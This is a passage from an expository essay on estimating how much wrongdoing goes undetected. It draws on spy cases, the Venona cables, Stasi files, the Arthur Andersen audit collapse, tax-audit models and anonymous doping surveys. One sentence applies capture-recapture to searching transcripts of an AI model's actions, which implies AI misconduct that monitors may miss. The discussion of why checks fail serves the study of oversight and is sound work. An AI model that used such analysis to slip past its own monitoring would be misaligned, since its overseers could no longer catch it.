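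On this model, if the average duration of an authority's cases drops soon after it adopts a new detection policy, the authority should conclude that its chance of catching cartels has gone down, rather than take the shorter durations as a sign of progress.

The result assumes that the chance of conviction is the same in every industry, that booms come and go at random from one period to the next, and that firms notice when the risk changes. Most importantly, it assumes that the cartels that gain least from colluding are also the shortest-lived, because a tougher policy destroys those cartels. Harrington and Chang noted that if the industries with the least to gain from collusion also had the steadiest profits, their cartels might last longest, and removing them could lower the average. They thought such cases would be uncommon. They also noted that the effect would probably be weaker where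 good and bad market conditions persist for a long time.

Something similar could happen among spies. A new monitoring program might scare off nervous amateurs, who would have been caught within months. The remaining spies would be more careful or have professional help, so the typical spying career in the next few years' case files would be longer. A program that scared off nobody but caught spies sooner would make it shorter.

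We can't choose between these using Herbig's figures, because her periods are at least ten years long and she doesn't tie them to any particular change in policy. We can't use the cartel result to predict her figures either, because Harrington and Chang compared the long run with the short-run peak, and their theorem doesn't establish whether durations end up above or below where they started. Applying their method to spies would require the date of a real change in security practice and enough cases before and after it.

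### What one long lag establishes

We can still learn something definite from an individual case. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1979, and the FBI arrested him in February 2001. Any checks the FBI ran on its own staff failed to stop him for nearly 22 years, although he was inactive for some of that time.

A search for wrongdoing can fail because its coverage (the share of relevant records that anyone examines) is too low, because its sensitivity (the probability that it flags a true case in those records) is too low, or because nobody follows up a flag it raises. These failures call for different remedies, but any of them could produce a lag of 22 years, so the lag alone doesn't show which one occurred.

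We hear about Hanssen because he lasted so long, so it is also hard to say how much his case should lower our opinion of the checks. If they had a 13% chance each year of catching an active spy, independently of earlier years, fewer than one spy in 20 would last 22 years, which seems to show that the real chance was lower. But if the FBI and the agencies it protects had a hundred spies, about five would last that long even at 13% a year, and those five would be the famous ones.

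The yearly checks are probably not independent, either. If a spy knows how his own agency looks for traitors, as Hanssen did, he can evade the same check every year for the same reason. Passing such checks for 22 years is then closer to one success than to 22 separate ones.

How a case ended matters as much as how long it took. The FBI found Hanssen by paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file on an American spy whose name the Russians had not known. A recording of his voice and fingerprints on a plastic bag identified him, after the FBI had spent years investigating the wrong man. The arrest shows that the FBI could buy a file and use it, but not that its internal security would ever have found him. Without the seller, he might have retired undetected.

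Manuel Rocha's case is similar. He was an American diplomat who became ambassador to Bolivia, and prosecutors say he was working for Cuba by 1981 at the latest. The FBI received information that he was a Cuban agent, from a source not named in the charges, and sent an undercover officer who posed as his new contact from Havana. Rocha talked freely about his decades of work for Cuba, and the FBI arrested him in December 2023. He had gone through repeated background investigations as a diplomat, and none of them had exposed him.

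Extending the earlier calculation shows why cases like these make lags a misleading measure of internal checks. Suppose an active spy faces two constant risks, a yearly rate a of discovery by his own organization and a yearly rate b of exposure from outside, by a defector, a purchased file or an informer. The average time until he is discovered or exposed is 1 ÷ (a + b). This average is the same for spies found by the organization and spies exposed from outside, because each lag ends with whichever event comes first.

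An average of 5.6 years requires a + b to be about 0.18. The organization's own checks could account for all of that, or a could equally be zero, in which case the internal checks catch no one and every arrest depends on a foreign official who decides to talk.

The useful figure in this model is the share of cases the organization discovered itself, a ÷ (a + b). If it found three of its 30 known spies and outsiders exposed the other 27, its own discovery rate is a tenth of the total rate, or about 2% a year. At that rate, the organization would take an average of 56 years to find a spy whom no outsider ever exposed, which is longer than most careers.

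## What did opened archives show about spies who were never caught?

The other side's records might show how many spies a security service never finds, which detection lags can't. An intelligence service has to keep track of the agents it runs, whether or not anyone catches them. If outsiders later read those records, they can calculate a detection rate as the share of recorded agents whom the authorities had already caught by other means.

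Comparing the number of spies in an archive with the number caught gives a detection rate only if both counts cover the same people and years, and the arrests did not result from the archive itself. Historians have had three large sources of this kind: Soviet cables that American codebreakers read, data from East Germany's foreign intelligence service, and notes that two former officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, made from its files. All three include spies whom nobody had caught, but none gives a clean detection rate.

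### The Soviet cables

In February 1943, US Army codebreakers, whose organization later became part of the NSA, began a project later named Venona. They studied telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad, many of which turned out to come from the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The Soviets enciphered them with one-time pads, pages of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if each page is used only once. The center that made the pads had duplicated some pages, which made it possible to break some of the messages. The Americans began to read KGB messages in 1946 and kept working on the same telegrams until 1980. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), the agency began to publish the translations, about 3,000 in all, in July 1995.

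In *Venona*, first published in 1999, Haynes and Klehr (2017) counted 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who, according to the cables, had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. American investigators matched fewer than half of them to real names. NSA's *Venona*, an internal history once classified top secret, gives a lower total. It counts 145 identified Americans in the cables who secretly served the KGB or the GRU, and suggests adding 100 for those still unidentified.

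| | Haynes and Klehr | NSA's internal history |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | roughly 150 to 174 | 145 |
| Unidentified | nearly 200 | about 100 |
| Total | 349 | about 245 |
| Share identified | 43% to 50% | 59% |

The two counts nearly agree on the identified agents and differ mainly over how many people the remaining cover names stand for. The KGB's New York traffic alone contains 322 unidentified cover names, but some belong to Russians, and one agent could have several. Harry Dexter White, a senior Treasury official, had three. A single cable from October 1944 announced 27 changes of cover name, and if the codebreakers couldn't read such an announcement, a renamed spy would look like two people.

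We can make a crude check by proportion. Investigators identified 221 cover names in the New York traffic. Some belonged to public figures or Soviet officers, and the rest represented 103 American agents. If the same ratio held for the 322 unidentified names, they would represent about 150 more agents, which is between the two estimates. However, the identified names aren't a random sample, since President Roosevelt was easy to recognize from context, while most of the unidentified names appear in three messages or fewer.

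### How many of them had been caught?

Neither history says how many of these people the authorities had caught without help from the cables, which we would need to know to calculate a detection rate. Convictions are a poor substitute. Haynes and Klehr named six spies in the cables who went on trial, including Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring in New York, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team working on the atomic bomb. Six out of 349 is less than 2%. The list leaves out Ethel Rosenberg, who stood trial with her husband, and Fuchs may not belong among the 349 because he was tried in Britain. But even 20 prosecutions would be only about 6%.

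The small number of convictions shows how rarely the government punished the people in the cables, but it is weak evidence of how many it found. Haynes and Klehr wrote that officials eased the other identified spies out of government or otherwise made them harmless. The convictions also weren't independent of the archive, because the cables had identified most of the Soviet spies whom American counterintelligence uncovered between 1948 and the mid-1950s.

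Elizabeth Bentley's accusations are better evidence of independent detection. She was a KGB courier who went to the FBI in 1945, before anyone had read a KGB cable, and accused several dozen government officials. Not all of them are among the 349. Haynes and Klehr listed another 139 people whom they knew only from sources other than the cables, and The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, a hostile review of their book, pointed out that this list includes at least three of the officials Bentley had accused. If "several dozen" means 40, she exposed at most 37 of the 349, or about 11%.

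Accusations didn't necessarily lead to arrests, either. When Bentley and another former agent, Whittaker Chambers, repeated their accusations before Congress in 1948, many officials dismissed the claims as hearsay, according to the CIA's documentary history *Venona*.

The cables give a rough minimum for the number of spies who escaped identification. After more than 30 years of work, American and British investigators had not identified between 100 and 200 of the agents. They may have known of a few of these people without connecting them to a cover name. For example, NSA's historian thought that two unidentified atomic spies might be Morris and Lona Cohen, a couple already known as Soviet agents. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the cases.

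### Theodore Hall

The FBI identified Theodore Hall as a Soviet spy, but the public did not learn about him for more than 40 years. Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the atomic bomb, when he gave a Soviet officer a report on the project in 1944. He had no cover name yet, so the Soviets' New York office sent Moscow his real name in a cable on November 12, along with his age, his university and his father's trade. Later cables use his cover name, Mlad.

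Haynes and Klehr wrote that Hall withstood FBI interrogation and that the cables were the government's only direct evidence against him. Prosecutors couldn't use the cables because they were secret, so he never stood trial.

Secrecy may have been only one obstacle to using the cables in court. The Nation quoted a 1956 memorandum in which Alan Belmont, then the FBI's third-ranking official, considered using them. He wanted to keep the Soviets from learning how much the Americans had read. He also expected defense lawyers to challenge the cables as hearsay, and he thought that the gaps and cover names in them would make it very hard to prove whom they described. The November cable clearly identified Hall, but defense lawyers could still have challenged it as hearsay.

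The secrecy hid the project from American courts more effectively than from the KGB. The Soviets already knew about it from William Weisband, their spy among the codebreakers. According to NSA's public history, Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer spying for Moscow, regularly received summaries of the translations.

Hall's discovery lag was four to seven years if we count to when American investigators identified him, between 1948 and 1951, and about half a century if we count to publication. PERSEREC's list of caught spies would not include him, because it leaves out wartime spies and is built around prosecutions. For the same reasons, we can't divide PERSEREC's totals by the 349.

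### How many agents did the cables miss?

The codebreakers read only a small part of the traffic. NSA's historian estimated how many messages the two main KGB offices sent to Moscow and how many the codebreakers translated, at least in part:

| Office and year | Messages sent | Translated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1,277 | 23 | 1.8% |
| New York, 1943 | 1,356 | 205 | 15% |
| New York, 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% |
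| New York, 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4% |
| Washington, 1945 | 2,338 | 36 | 1.5% |

Together these come to 733 of 7,030 messages, or about one in ten. That doesn't mean that the cables reveal only a tenth of the agents, because an agent needs to appear in only one readable message. If each message has a probability r of being readable, independently of the others, and an agent appears in k of them, then:

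chance that the archive reveals the agent = 1 − (1 − r)^k

An agent who appeared in three New York messages in 1944 had an 86% chance of being in at least one that codebreakers could read. For an agent who appeared in three Washington messages in 1945, the chance was under 5%, and even ten appearances would raise it to only 14%. The calculation supports the NSA historian's guess that the 1944 traffic contains almost all the cover names then in use in New York and San Francisco. It also suggests that agents who began reporting through Washington in 1945 are mostly missing from the decrypted messages.

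The readable messages weren't spread evenly over time. 165 of the 205 translations from 1943 are of messages sent between May and July. An agent active only that autumn could easily have escaped notice, however often the KGB mentioned him. Many translations also have long gaps where a name might have been.

The cables omit or barely mention some known agents. The codebreakers could read nothing from the KGB's Los Angeles office, and the cables don't identify Steve Nelson, a veteran KGB contact in California. They contain only one clear reference to Alger Hiss, the State Department official whom Chambers accused of spying and who went to prison for perjury. GRU agents are especially likely to be missing, because the codebreakers had much less success with GRU messages. So even a correct count of the agents in the cables would understate the number who were active.

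### East Germany's foreign intelligence files

East Germany's records became available because the country ceased to exist. Its foreign intelligence service was a branch of the Stasi, the secret police. In 1990 the authorities allowed the service to dissolve itself, and its officers destroyed most of their files. But the CIA had obtained microfilms of the card index of names, known as Rosenholz, and later gave Germany copies. Archivists also decoded surviving tapes of SIRA, a database of information the service's agents had sent from 1969 on. SIRA lists each agent by code name and registration number, and the cards can link that number to a person.

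In a talk at the Hoover Institution (2024), Milan Quentel, an economist using these data to study what makes spies productive, said that about 8,000 spies sent in some 365,000 pieces of information. Around 1,500 were still active by 1989, most of them in West Germany.

This second number is about as close as any archive comes to a count of uncaught spies. Nobody had found these 1,500 people when the Berlin Wall fell, unless West German counterintelligence was secretly watching some of them. They number about seven times as many as the Americans on PERSEREC's list, which covers 68 years and every foreign service. The Stasi recruited one of them, Rainer Rupp, as a student in 1967, and he became its best source at NATO headquarters. The German authorities arrested him in 1993, after East Germany had ceased to exist.

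Dividing West Germany's espionage convictions before 1990 by the 8,000 spies would not show what share of them were caught, because the two counts cover different people. West German courts also convicted agents of the Soviet Union, of East German military intelligence and of other parts of the Stasi, and some of the convictions came before the database began. Using convictions after 1990 instead would mostly measure how useful the archive was to prosecutors, who often relied on the opened files and on former Stasi officers.

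The database also leaves out some failures, because it records people who sent information. A recruit whom the West Germans arrested before his first delivery wouldn't appear in it, though PERSEREC's list includes such people. Rupp delivered nothing for his first seven years, although the Stasi was already paying and training him. If the police had arrested him during that time, he would appear in the court records but not in the database.

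When someone asked Quentel about spies who got caught, he said that the data show when a spy's reports suddenly stop but not why. The spy may have quit or been arrested, or the Stasi may have withdrawn him because it was worried. To find out, a researcher would have to match agents to arrest records one by one.

That matching could give the yearly chance of detection. If 1,500 agents were active in a given year, 30 arrests would mean a 2% chance, and 150 would mean 10%. The count would have to include only arrests of this service's agents that were made without the help of its files.

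Quentel's team has also looked for the real names behind the code names. They used 17,000 pages of historical research, supplemented by newspapers, to assemble career histories for roughly 250 of the 8,000. Quentel acknowledged that these spies were more famous and more productive than the rest. The American arrest record probably has the opposite bias, with clumsy beginners overrepresented. So we can't correct for selection simply by assuming that the missing spies were always better than the known ones.

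### The notes of two KGB officers

Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate, spent years secretly copying from its files. He defected to Britain in 1992 and brought his notes with him.

The most famous British case to emerge from Mitrokhin's notes is Melita Norwood, a secretary at a metals research association that did work for Britain's atomic bomb project. She began helping the Soviets in the 1930s and continued for decades. The public learned of her in September 1999, when she was 87 and a book based on the notes was about to appear. MI5, the British security service, had already come to regard her as a security risk by 1965, but decided not to question her for fear of revealing its methods. She was never prosecuted.

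Norwood therefore has a lag of about 30 years if we count MI5's suspicion as discovery, and more than 60 if we count from publication. We can hardly call her undetected, but she doesn't belong in a count of arrests either. Suppose the notes listed ten British agents, of whom MI5 had arrested four, suspected three and never noticed three. The detection rate would be 40% if we counted only arrests, and 70% if we also counted suspects like Norwood. The real notes can't give us a rate, because they contain what one man managed to copy from files spanning decades and many countries, not a complete list of the agents in any one place and time.

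The American cables could not have filled this gap. The codebreakers read KGB London traffic from only one week of September 1945, and NSA's historian thought at least 150 cover names were missing from the London total.

In 1993 the Russians let Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, study and take notes on Stalin-era files about operations in the United States. *Spies*, by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, is a new history of Soviet espionage in America based on his notebooks. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) cross-indexes the notebooks with the Venona cables, so readers can check whether an agent appears in both.

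The notebooks include a Soviet list of "failures" in the United States between 1938 and 1948, meaning agents the KGB believed had been exposed. If we also had a full list of its agents for that decade, we could calculate the share it believed had been exposed. That figure would still leave out any agent the FBI had identified without the KGB's knowledge.

However, the list may not be independent of American sources. It names one group of agents after "Karl", a name Chambers said he had used in the Communist underground. According to *Gorsky's List*, an essay on a website that defends Hiss, "Karl" wasn't an operational code name, and the Soviet officer who compiled the list apparently took it from reports of the 1948 American investigations. If he took some of his agents' names from the same reports, the list would partly repeat Chambers's accusations and couldn't confirm them.

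### How far can we trust the lists?

An officer who wants to impress headquarters may describe a friendly acquaintance as a valuable source. The Nation called the list of 349 "heavily padded". It cited Walter Bernstein, a screenwriter who appears by his real name in a single cable. The cable reports that he promised to write an account of a trip to Yugoslavia, but Bernstein said he never wrote one for Soviet intelligence. The KGB certainly received information from Frank Coe, a Treasury official, but fuller files from Moscow suggest he thought it was going to the American Communist Party.

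NSA's internal history warns that a name in the Soviet messages is not certain proof of involvement with Soviet intelligence. Some of the people named could even have been working with the FBI, as Cuba's double agents later worked against the CIA. But its author thought most cases were fairly clear. If Soviet intelligence's New York office described someone as a Communist Party member who was devoted to Stalin's cause, wanted to help the Soviets and came recommended by other agents, he thought it hardly mattered whether Moscow had approved the recruitment yet.

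Headquarters also checked the information officers sent in. In March 1945 Moscow sent New York an item-by-item evaluation of the atomic material from Fuchs and Hall. An officer could exaggerate a source's enthusiasm far more easily than he could invent the technical details of a uranium plant. In East Germany, Quentel said, a separate unit graded the information, and its staff often didn't know the officers who had sent it in. These checks make it unlikely that a productive agent was imaginary, though they do less to rule out padding among contacts who delivered very little.

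Identifications of cover names can also be wrong. The FBI first thought the cover name Antenna belonged to Joseph Weichbrod, a Communist of about the right age who had attended the right college, worked at the right army base and had a wife named Ethel. It later established that Antenna was Julius Rosenberg.

A mistake of this kind does not change the number of agents, but it can change how many of them count as caught. In 1979 investigators decided that an atomic spy called Quantum was Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had long since defected to the Soviet Union. Vassiliev's notebooks instead point to another physicist, Boris Podolsky, who lived out his life in the United States without being exposed. If Quantum was Podolsky, he belongs among the spies who were never caught rather than among the known traitors.

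People already under suspicion may be easier to find in the archive. The Nation pointed out that investigators used FBI files, including the accusations of Bentley and Chambers, to work out who was behind the cover names. They were therefore more likely to recognize someone a defector had already named. This affects any comparison between the list of people already suspected and the list of people identified in the archive, including capture-recapture, which estimates a hidden total from how much two lists overlap.

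The release of the Venona cables may have had a similar effect. NSA's *Treatment of names in VENONA translations* explains that the agency published the names of people whom the government had prosecuted for espionage or the FBI had already named in connection with it. The agency withheld some other names that appeared in ambiguous contexts. Anyone who counted only the published names would overestimate the share of agents who were already known.

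We can set out the two main errors in one formula:

true number of agents = number listed × share of them who were knowing agents ÷ share of all knowing agents who are listed

If 70% of the 349 people on Haynes and Klehr's list were knowing agents, the list contains about 244 real ones, which happens to be close to the NSA historian's total. If the cables reveal 90% of all the agents, there were about 271 in total, and if they reveal only half, there were about 489. Counting people who weren't knowing agents makes a service's detection rate look too low, while leaving out real agents makes it look too high, so we can't tell whether 349 is too high or too low until we know the size of both errors.

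Historians have also challenged particular entries in the notes. For example, Kisseloff (2009), writing in Hiss's defense, argued that Hiss couldn't have recruited Noel Field, another State Department official, at the time given in the documents, because Field was out of the country. An error about a date is a reason to look for a second source before adding someone to the total, though it doesn't prove that the rest of a file is false.

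### Would the same rate apply elsewhere?

Even if we knew the exact detection rate for wartime Washington, it would be a poor guide to later periods. The Soviet Union was an American ally, and thousands of its officers, engineers and technicians came to the United States to arrange military aid. The American Communist Party helped to find recruits. President Truman didn't order comprehensive security vetting of federal employees until 1947. These conditions had largely disappeared by the 1980s, when most of the spies on PERSEREC's list were volunteers. Vassiliev's notebooks don't fill the gap, because the history based on them deals mainly with the years before the Cold War (The Wilson Quarterly, 2009).

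East Germany had unusual advantages. Its agents shared a language and a recent history with the people they spied on, and could cross the border posing as ordinary refugees. A service without these advantages might have lost a much larger share of its agents, or recruited far fewer.

The services whose records we can read are also unusual. The Soviet cables became readable because of a manufacturing error, and the East German data became available because the state collapsed. Quentel observed that Russia and the United States still have reasons to protect their old secrets. A service that avoids such failures may also be better at hiding its agents. If so, these archives make spies look easier to catch than they are.

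## How can undetected wrongdoing be counted without an archive?

For most kinds of wrongdoing, no archive like the Soviet cables exists. Nobody keeps secret files on companies that falsify their accounts or a register of people who evade tax. Economists and sports scientists have had to find other evidence to estimate how much fraud, evasion or doping goes undetected.

A count of caught offenders can't separate the base rate from the detection rate, so researchers need a second measurement that depends on the two rates differently. They have obtained one by comparing groups that faced different levels of scrutiny, checking how far two lists of cases overlap, comparing investigators with one another, surveying people anonymously, and retesting old evidence. Each approach requires an assumption that researchers can't fully check with the data.

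### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest auditing firms in the United States and audited about a fifth of the country's large public companies. One client was Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke late that year. Suspicion spread to Andersen's other clients, and Andersen soon collapsed. Those clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for problems Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also searched these companies for scandals like Enron's.

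In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) treated Arthur Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to fail, so fear of the extra scrutiny that followed couldn't have discouraged these frauds.

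If the two groups were equally fraudulent, their base rates cancel when we divide the share of companies caught in one group by the share caught in the other:

share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught = normal detection rate ÷ detection rate under extra scrutiny

If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, the last term is 1, and the ratio on the left is the normal detection rate. The study used four measures of misconduct. It reports the total number of cases and the ratio for each, from which we can work out the number in each group:

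| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Enforcement actions by the financial regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

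The authors trusted the first two measures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but much less likely to discover, for example, that an auction house has been fixing prices and hiding it from shareholders. Pooling these two measures gave a normal detection rate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. On this estimate, two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected.

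Dyck and colleagues estimated how common fraud is by dividing the known cases by this rate. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 gives 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any court could rule on intent.

The 10% figure applies a detection rate measured on accounting violations to a broader class of lawsuits. Using the lawsuits' own ratio of 0.47 gives 7.2%. There is good reason to distrust that ratio, since new auditors have no role in uncovering some of the misconduct behind the lawsuits. But applying the accounting rate assumes that such misconduct is as hard to detect as false accounting, and the 7% to 14% interval doesn't include uncertainty about that assumption.

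The study presents two-thirds as a lower bound on the undetected share, because the extra scrutiny probably didn't expose everything. If it exposed only 70% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, a ratio of 0.33 would mean a normal detection rate of 23% (0.33 × 0.7), and 77% of frauds would go undetected. Enron also made regulators and auditors more suspicious of companies that had never employed Andersen. If more frauds were caught in the comparison group as a result, the ratio overstates the share caught in normal times.

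### Were Andersen's clients typical?

The lower bound depends on the assumption that the two groups were equally likely to commit fraud before the collapse. If Andersen's clients were 50% more likely to commit fraud, a ratio of 0.33 would imply a normal detection rate of 50%. The study's estimate of the undetected share would then be too high, so it would not be a lower bound.

Dyck and colleagues checked in several ways whether Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies. Between 1998 and 2000, 7.0% of Andersen's clients and 8.5% of other companies had committed frauds that led to lawsuits. For corrected accounts, the figures were 16.4% and 13.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, these are again counts of caught offenders. A lax auditor might attract clients who cheat more and also catch fewer of them, in which case the number caught would look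 normal.

A better check uses scores that accounting researchers have developed to predict manipulation from signs in a company's published figures, such as a sudden rise in unpaid sales. Researchers can calculate these scores whether or not anyone has caught the company. With industry, size and finances held constant, Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies. Earlier research had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city. But Andersen's large Texas clients showed no such difference when matched with similar companies, and leaving out Texas hardly changed the four ratios.

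Andersen also had more clients in utilities and communications than its rivals, and fewer banks and computer companies. The ratio for corrected accounts stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the authors leave out. The ratio for auditor-exposed fraud is much less stable, rising from 0.29 to 0.59 without communications and transport companies, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from 1. The published figures imply that four of the seven Andersen cases were in that sector. The authors described their results as substantially unchanged, which is true for corrected accounts but not for auditor-exposed fraud.

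The last check repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had presumably faded. If the groups were alike, the ratios should be near 1. They were 1.12 for corrected accounts and 0.98 for enforcement actions. These two results also count against the idea that scrutiny merely exposed frauds a few years early, since former Andersen clients would then have had fewer left to find. The ratio for lawsuits was 0.63, but with only 53 cases it isn't significantly different from 1 or clearly different from the earlier 0.47.

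These checks can't rule out the possibility that scrutiny creates cases as well as revealing them. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that another auditor would reasonably have accepted, and the method would count each such correction as evidence of hidden misconduct at other companies. Corrected accounts are the measure most open to this error, and they supply most of the cases behind the 0.33 figure.

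### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch and counts the marked fish in it. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works with two lists of known offenders:

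N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of people on both. Suppose that a company's auditors have found 20 embezzlers and a telephone hotline has identified 15, and that five people are on both lists. The hotline found five of the auditors' 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all embezzlers, there are 60 of them:

N = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

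The two lists together name 30 people, so 30 more remain unknown.

With such short lists, chance can change the estimate a lot. Even if the true total is 60, the overlap could easily be three or seven, and the formula would then give 100 or 43. If an embezzler appears under different names on the two lists, the estimate will be too high because the match is missed and the overlap looks too small.

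The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when some offenders are easier to catch by any method.

Suppose there are 200 offenders, 50 careless and 150 careful. Each of two methods catches 40% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones, so each list has about 20 careless offenders and three careful ones. About eight careless offenders and almost no careful ones are on both lists. The formula gives 23 × 23 ÷ 8, or about 66, when the true number is 200. The estimate is roughly the number of careless offenders and leaves out most of the careful ones.

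We can write the size of this error as:

estimated total ≈ true total ÷ (1 + C ÷ (p₁ × p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average chances of getting onto each list, and C is the covariance between people's chances of getting onto one list and the other. C is positive when the people most likely to be on one list are also the most likely to be on the other. The estimate is too low if C is positive or if one investigation tips off the other. A capture-recapture estimate from two such lists is therefore better read as a minimum.

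Arrests can push the estimate too high instead, because a security service does not release the spies it catches as the biologist releases the fish. Suppose a country has 60 spies and its internal monitoring catches 20. Informers later expose a quarter of the remaining 40, which gives a second list of ten. Nobody is on both lists, because the first 20 were already in prison, so the formula requires dividing by zero. If one spy happened to be exposed by both routes at the same time, the formula would give 20 × 10 ÷ 1, or 200, more than three times the true number.

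One of the two errors raises an estimate based on arrests and the other lowers it, so we can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. A service could avoid the removal problem by comparing lists that don't depend on who was still free, such as a defector's list of agents, which can include people already in prison. Searching stored records, such as the transcripts of an AI model's actions, also avoids the problem, because a second search can find the same cases as the first.

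### Modeling the offense and the search together

Economists can sometimes separate offending from detection if they know how each case was investigated, including the cases in which the investigator found nothing.

*Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) estimates undetected offenses using a model with two equations, one for whether a person commits the offense and one for whether the investigator detects it. When an investigation finds nothing, either the person was innocent or the investigator missed the offense, and the model gives each possibility a probability.

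To separate the two equations, there must be something that affects detection but not offending, and something else that affects offending but not detection. In tax audits, the skill of the examiner can play the first role, because taxpayers don't know who will examine their returns when they fill them in. The taxpayer's occupation might play the second. Suppose that two examiners find evasion on the following shares of comparable returns:

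| | Farmers | Other taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 40% | 20% |
| Examiner B | 20% | 10% |

If occupation doesn't affect how easy evasion is to detect, farmers evade twice as often as other taxpayers. If the returns were assigned without regard to guilt, examiner A is twice as good at detecting evasion as examiner B. But the table doesn't show how many people evade. Examiner A may catch every evader, in which case 40% of farmers and 20% of the others evade. Or he may catch only half, in which case the true figures are 80% and 40%. We can conclude only that he catches at least 40% of evaders, because no more than 100% of farmers can be evading.

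*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) warns that a multiplicative model of this kind can estimate relative rates but not absolute ones. Other mathematical forms give an absolute figure, but it depends partly on the assumed shape of the equations. Feinstein suggested thinking of the model as finding the best examiners in the data and measuring everyone else against them. If the model treats the best examiners as nearly perfect when they catch only 80% of evasion, an estimated average detection rate of 50% should be 40%.

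The 1991 study applied the method to Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of American tax returns for 1982 and 1985. In this version, an examiner could detect part of the evasion on a return, not just all or none of it. For each year, Feinstein estimated a separate detection effect for each of 43 examiners who had handled at least 15 cases. These effects varied widely, and differences between examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers did. On average, examiners detected about half of the money evaded.

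Comparison with an IRS method supports this estimate. IRS staff had earlier re-examined some returns using information records unavailable to the first examiners, and the IRS had used the extra evasion they found to estimate the total. For 1987, the IRS method put total lost tax at $84.9 billion, and Feinstein's put it at $83.7 billion. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods rest on very different principles, but parts of both totals, such as corporate evasion, came from the same IRS figures.

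Other results are less reassuring. Examiners should find it easier to spot false deductions, which leave a paper trail, than hidden income. But when Feinstein modeled the two separately, the estimated detection rate was lower for deductions, a result he called "somewhat troubling". He also tried assuming that examiners detect all false deductions. For the same examiners and taxpayers, this change to the model raised the 1985 estimate of total evasion from 1.96 to 2.77 times the detected amount, which lowered the estimated share that examiners found from 51% to 36%.

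Estimates of corporate misconduct vary even more widely. Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate at one-third, but they cited a model by Zakolyukina in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their company's accounts and only 6% of manipulation is detected. The two rates don't directly contradict each other, because Zakolyukina's model defines manipulation broadly. But anyone who quotes a detection rate from a joint model needs to say what counts as an offense and which assumption fixes the absolute level.

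### Asking athletes anonymously

Doping in sport is useful for studying detection because there are both official tests and anonymous surveys. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich, Pope and colleagues compared the two at events in 2011. They surveyed 1,203 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and 965 at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. About 93% of the athletes they approached agreed to take part.

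The survey used a randomized-response method to keep each person's answer private. Athletes thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly broken doping rules in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and couldn't know which question it answered.

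They could still estimate the total, because they knew how often each question should come up:

share who doped = (share answering yes − 0.329 × 0.5) ÷ 0.671

Out of 1,000 athletes, about 329 would get the birthday question, and half of them, or about 165, would say yes. If 457 athletes said yes in all, the other 292 must have come from the 671 who answered the doping question, or about 44% of that group.

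The estimate was 43.6% for the World Championships (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% for the Pan-Arab Games (52.4% to 61.8%). Official tests caught two of 440 athletes, or 0.5%, at the World Championships and 24 of 670, or 3.6%, at the Pan-Arab Games. An athlete who had stopped taking a drug months before could truthfully admit doping and still test negative, but it is hard to explain such a large gap between the survey and the tests by timing alone.

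The method assumes that athletes understand the instructions, follow them and tell the truth. Dopers who lie make the estimate too low, while athletes who tap "yes" without reading make it too high. If 20% of athletes had doped but 23% of all respondents tapped "yes" without reading, the estimate would be about 44%.

Ulrich and colleagues noticed that the fastest respondents said yes more often. After they removed the fastest 30% or more, the estimates fell to 30–31% for the World Championships and 45–49% for the Pan-Arab Games. They treated about 30% and 45% as cautious minimums. They also argued that random answers would make little difference, because random answers pull the estimate toward 50% and it was already close to 50%.

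### A second survey with a different answer

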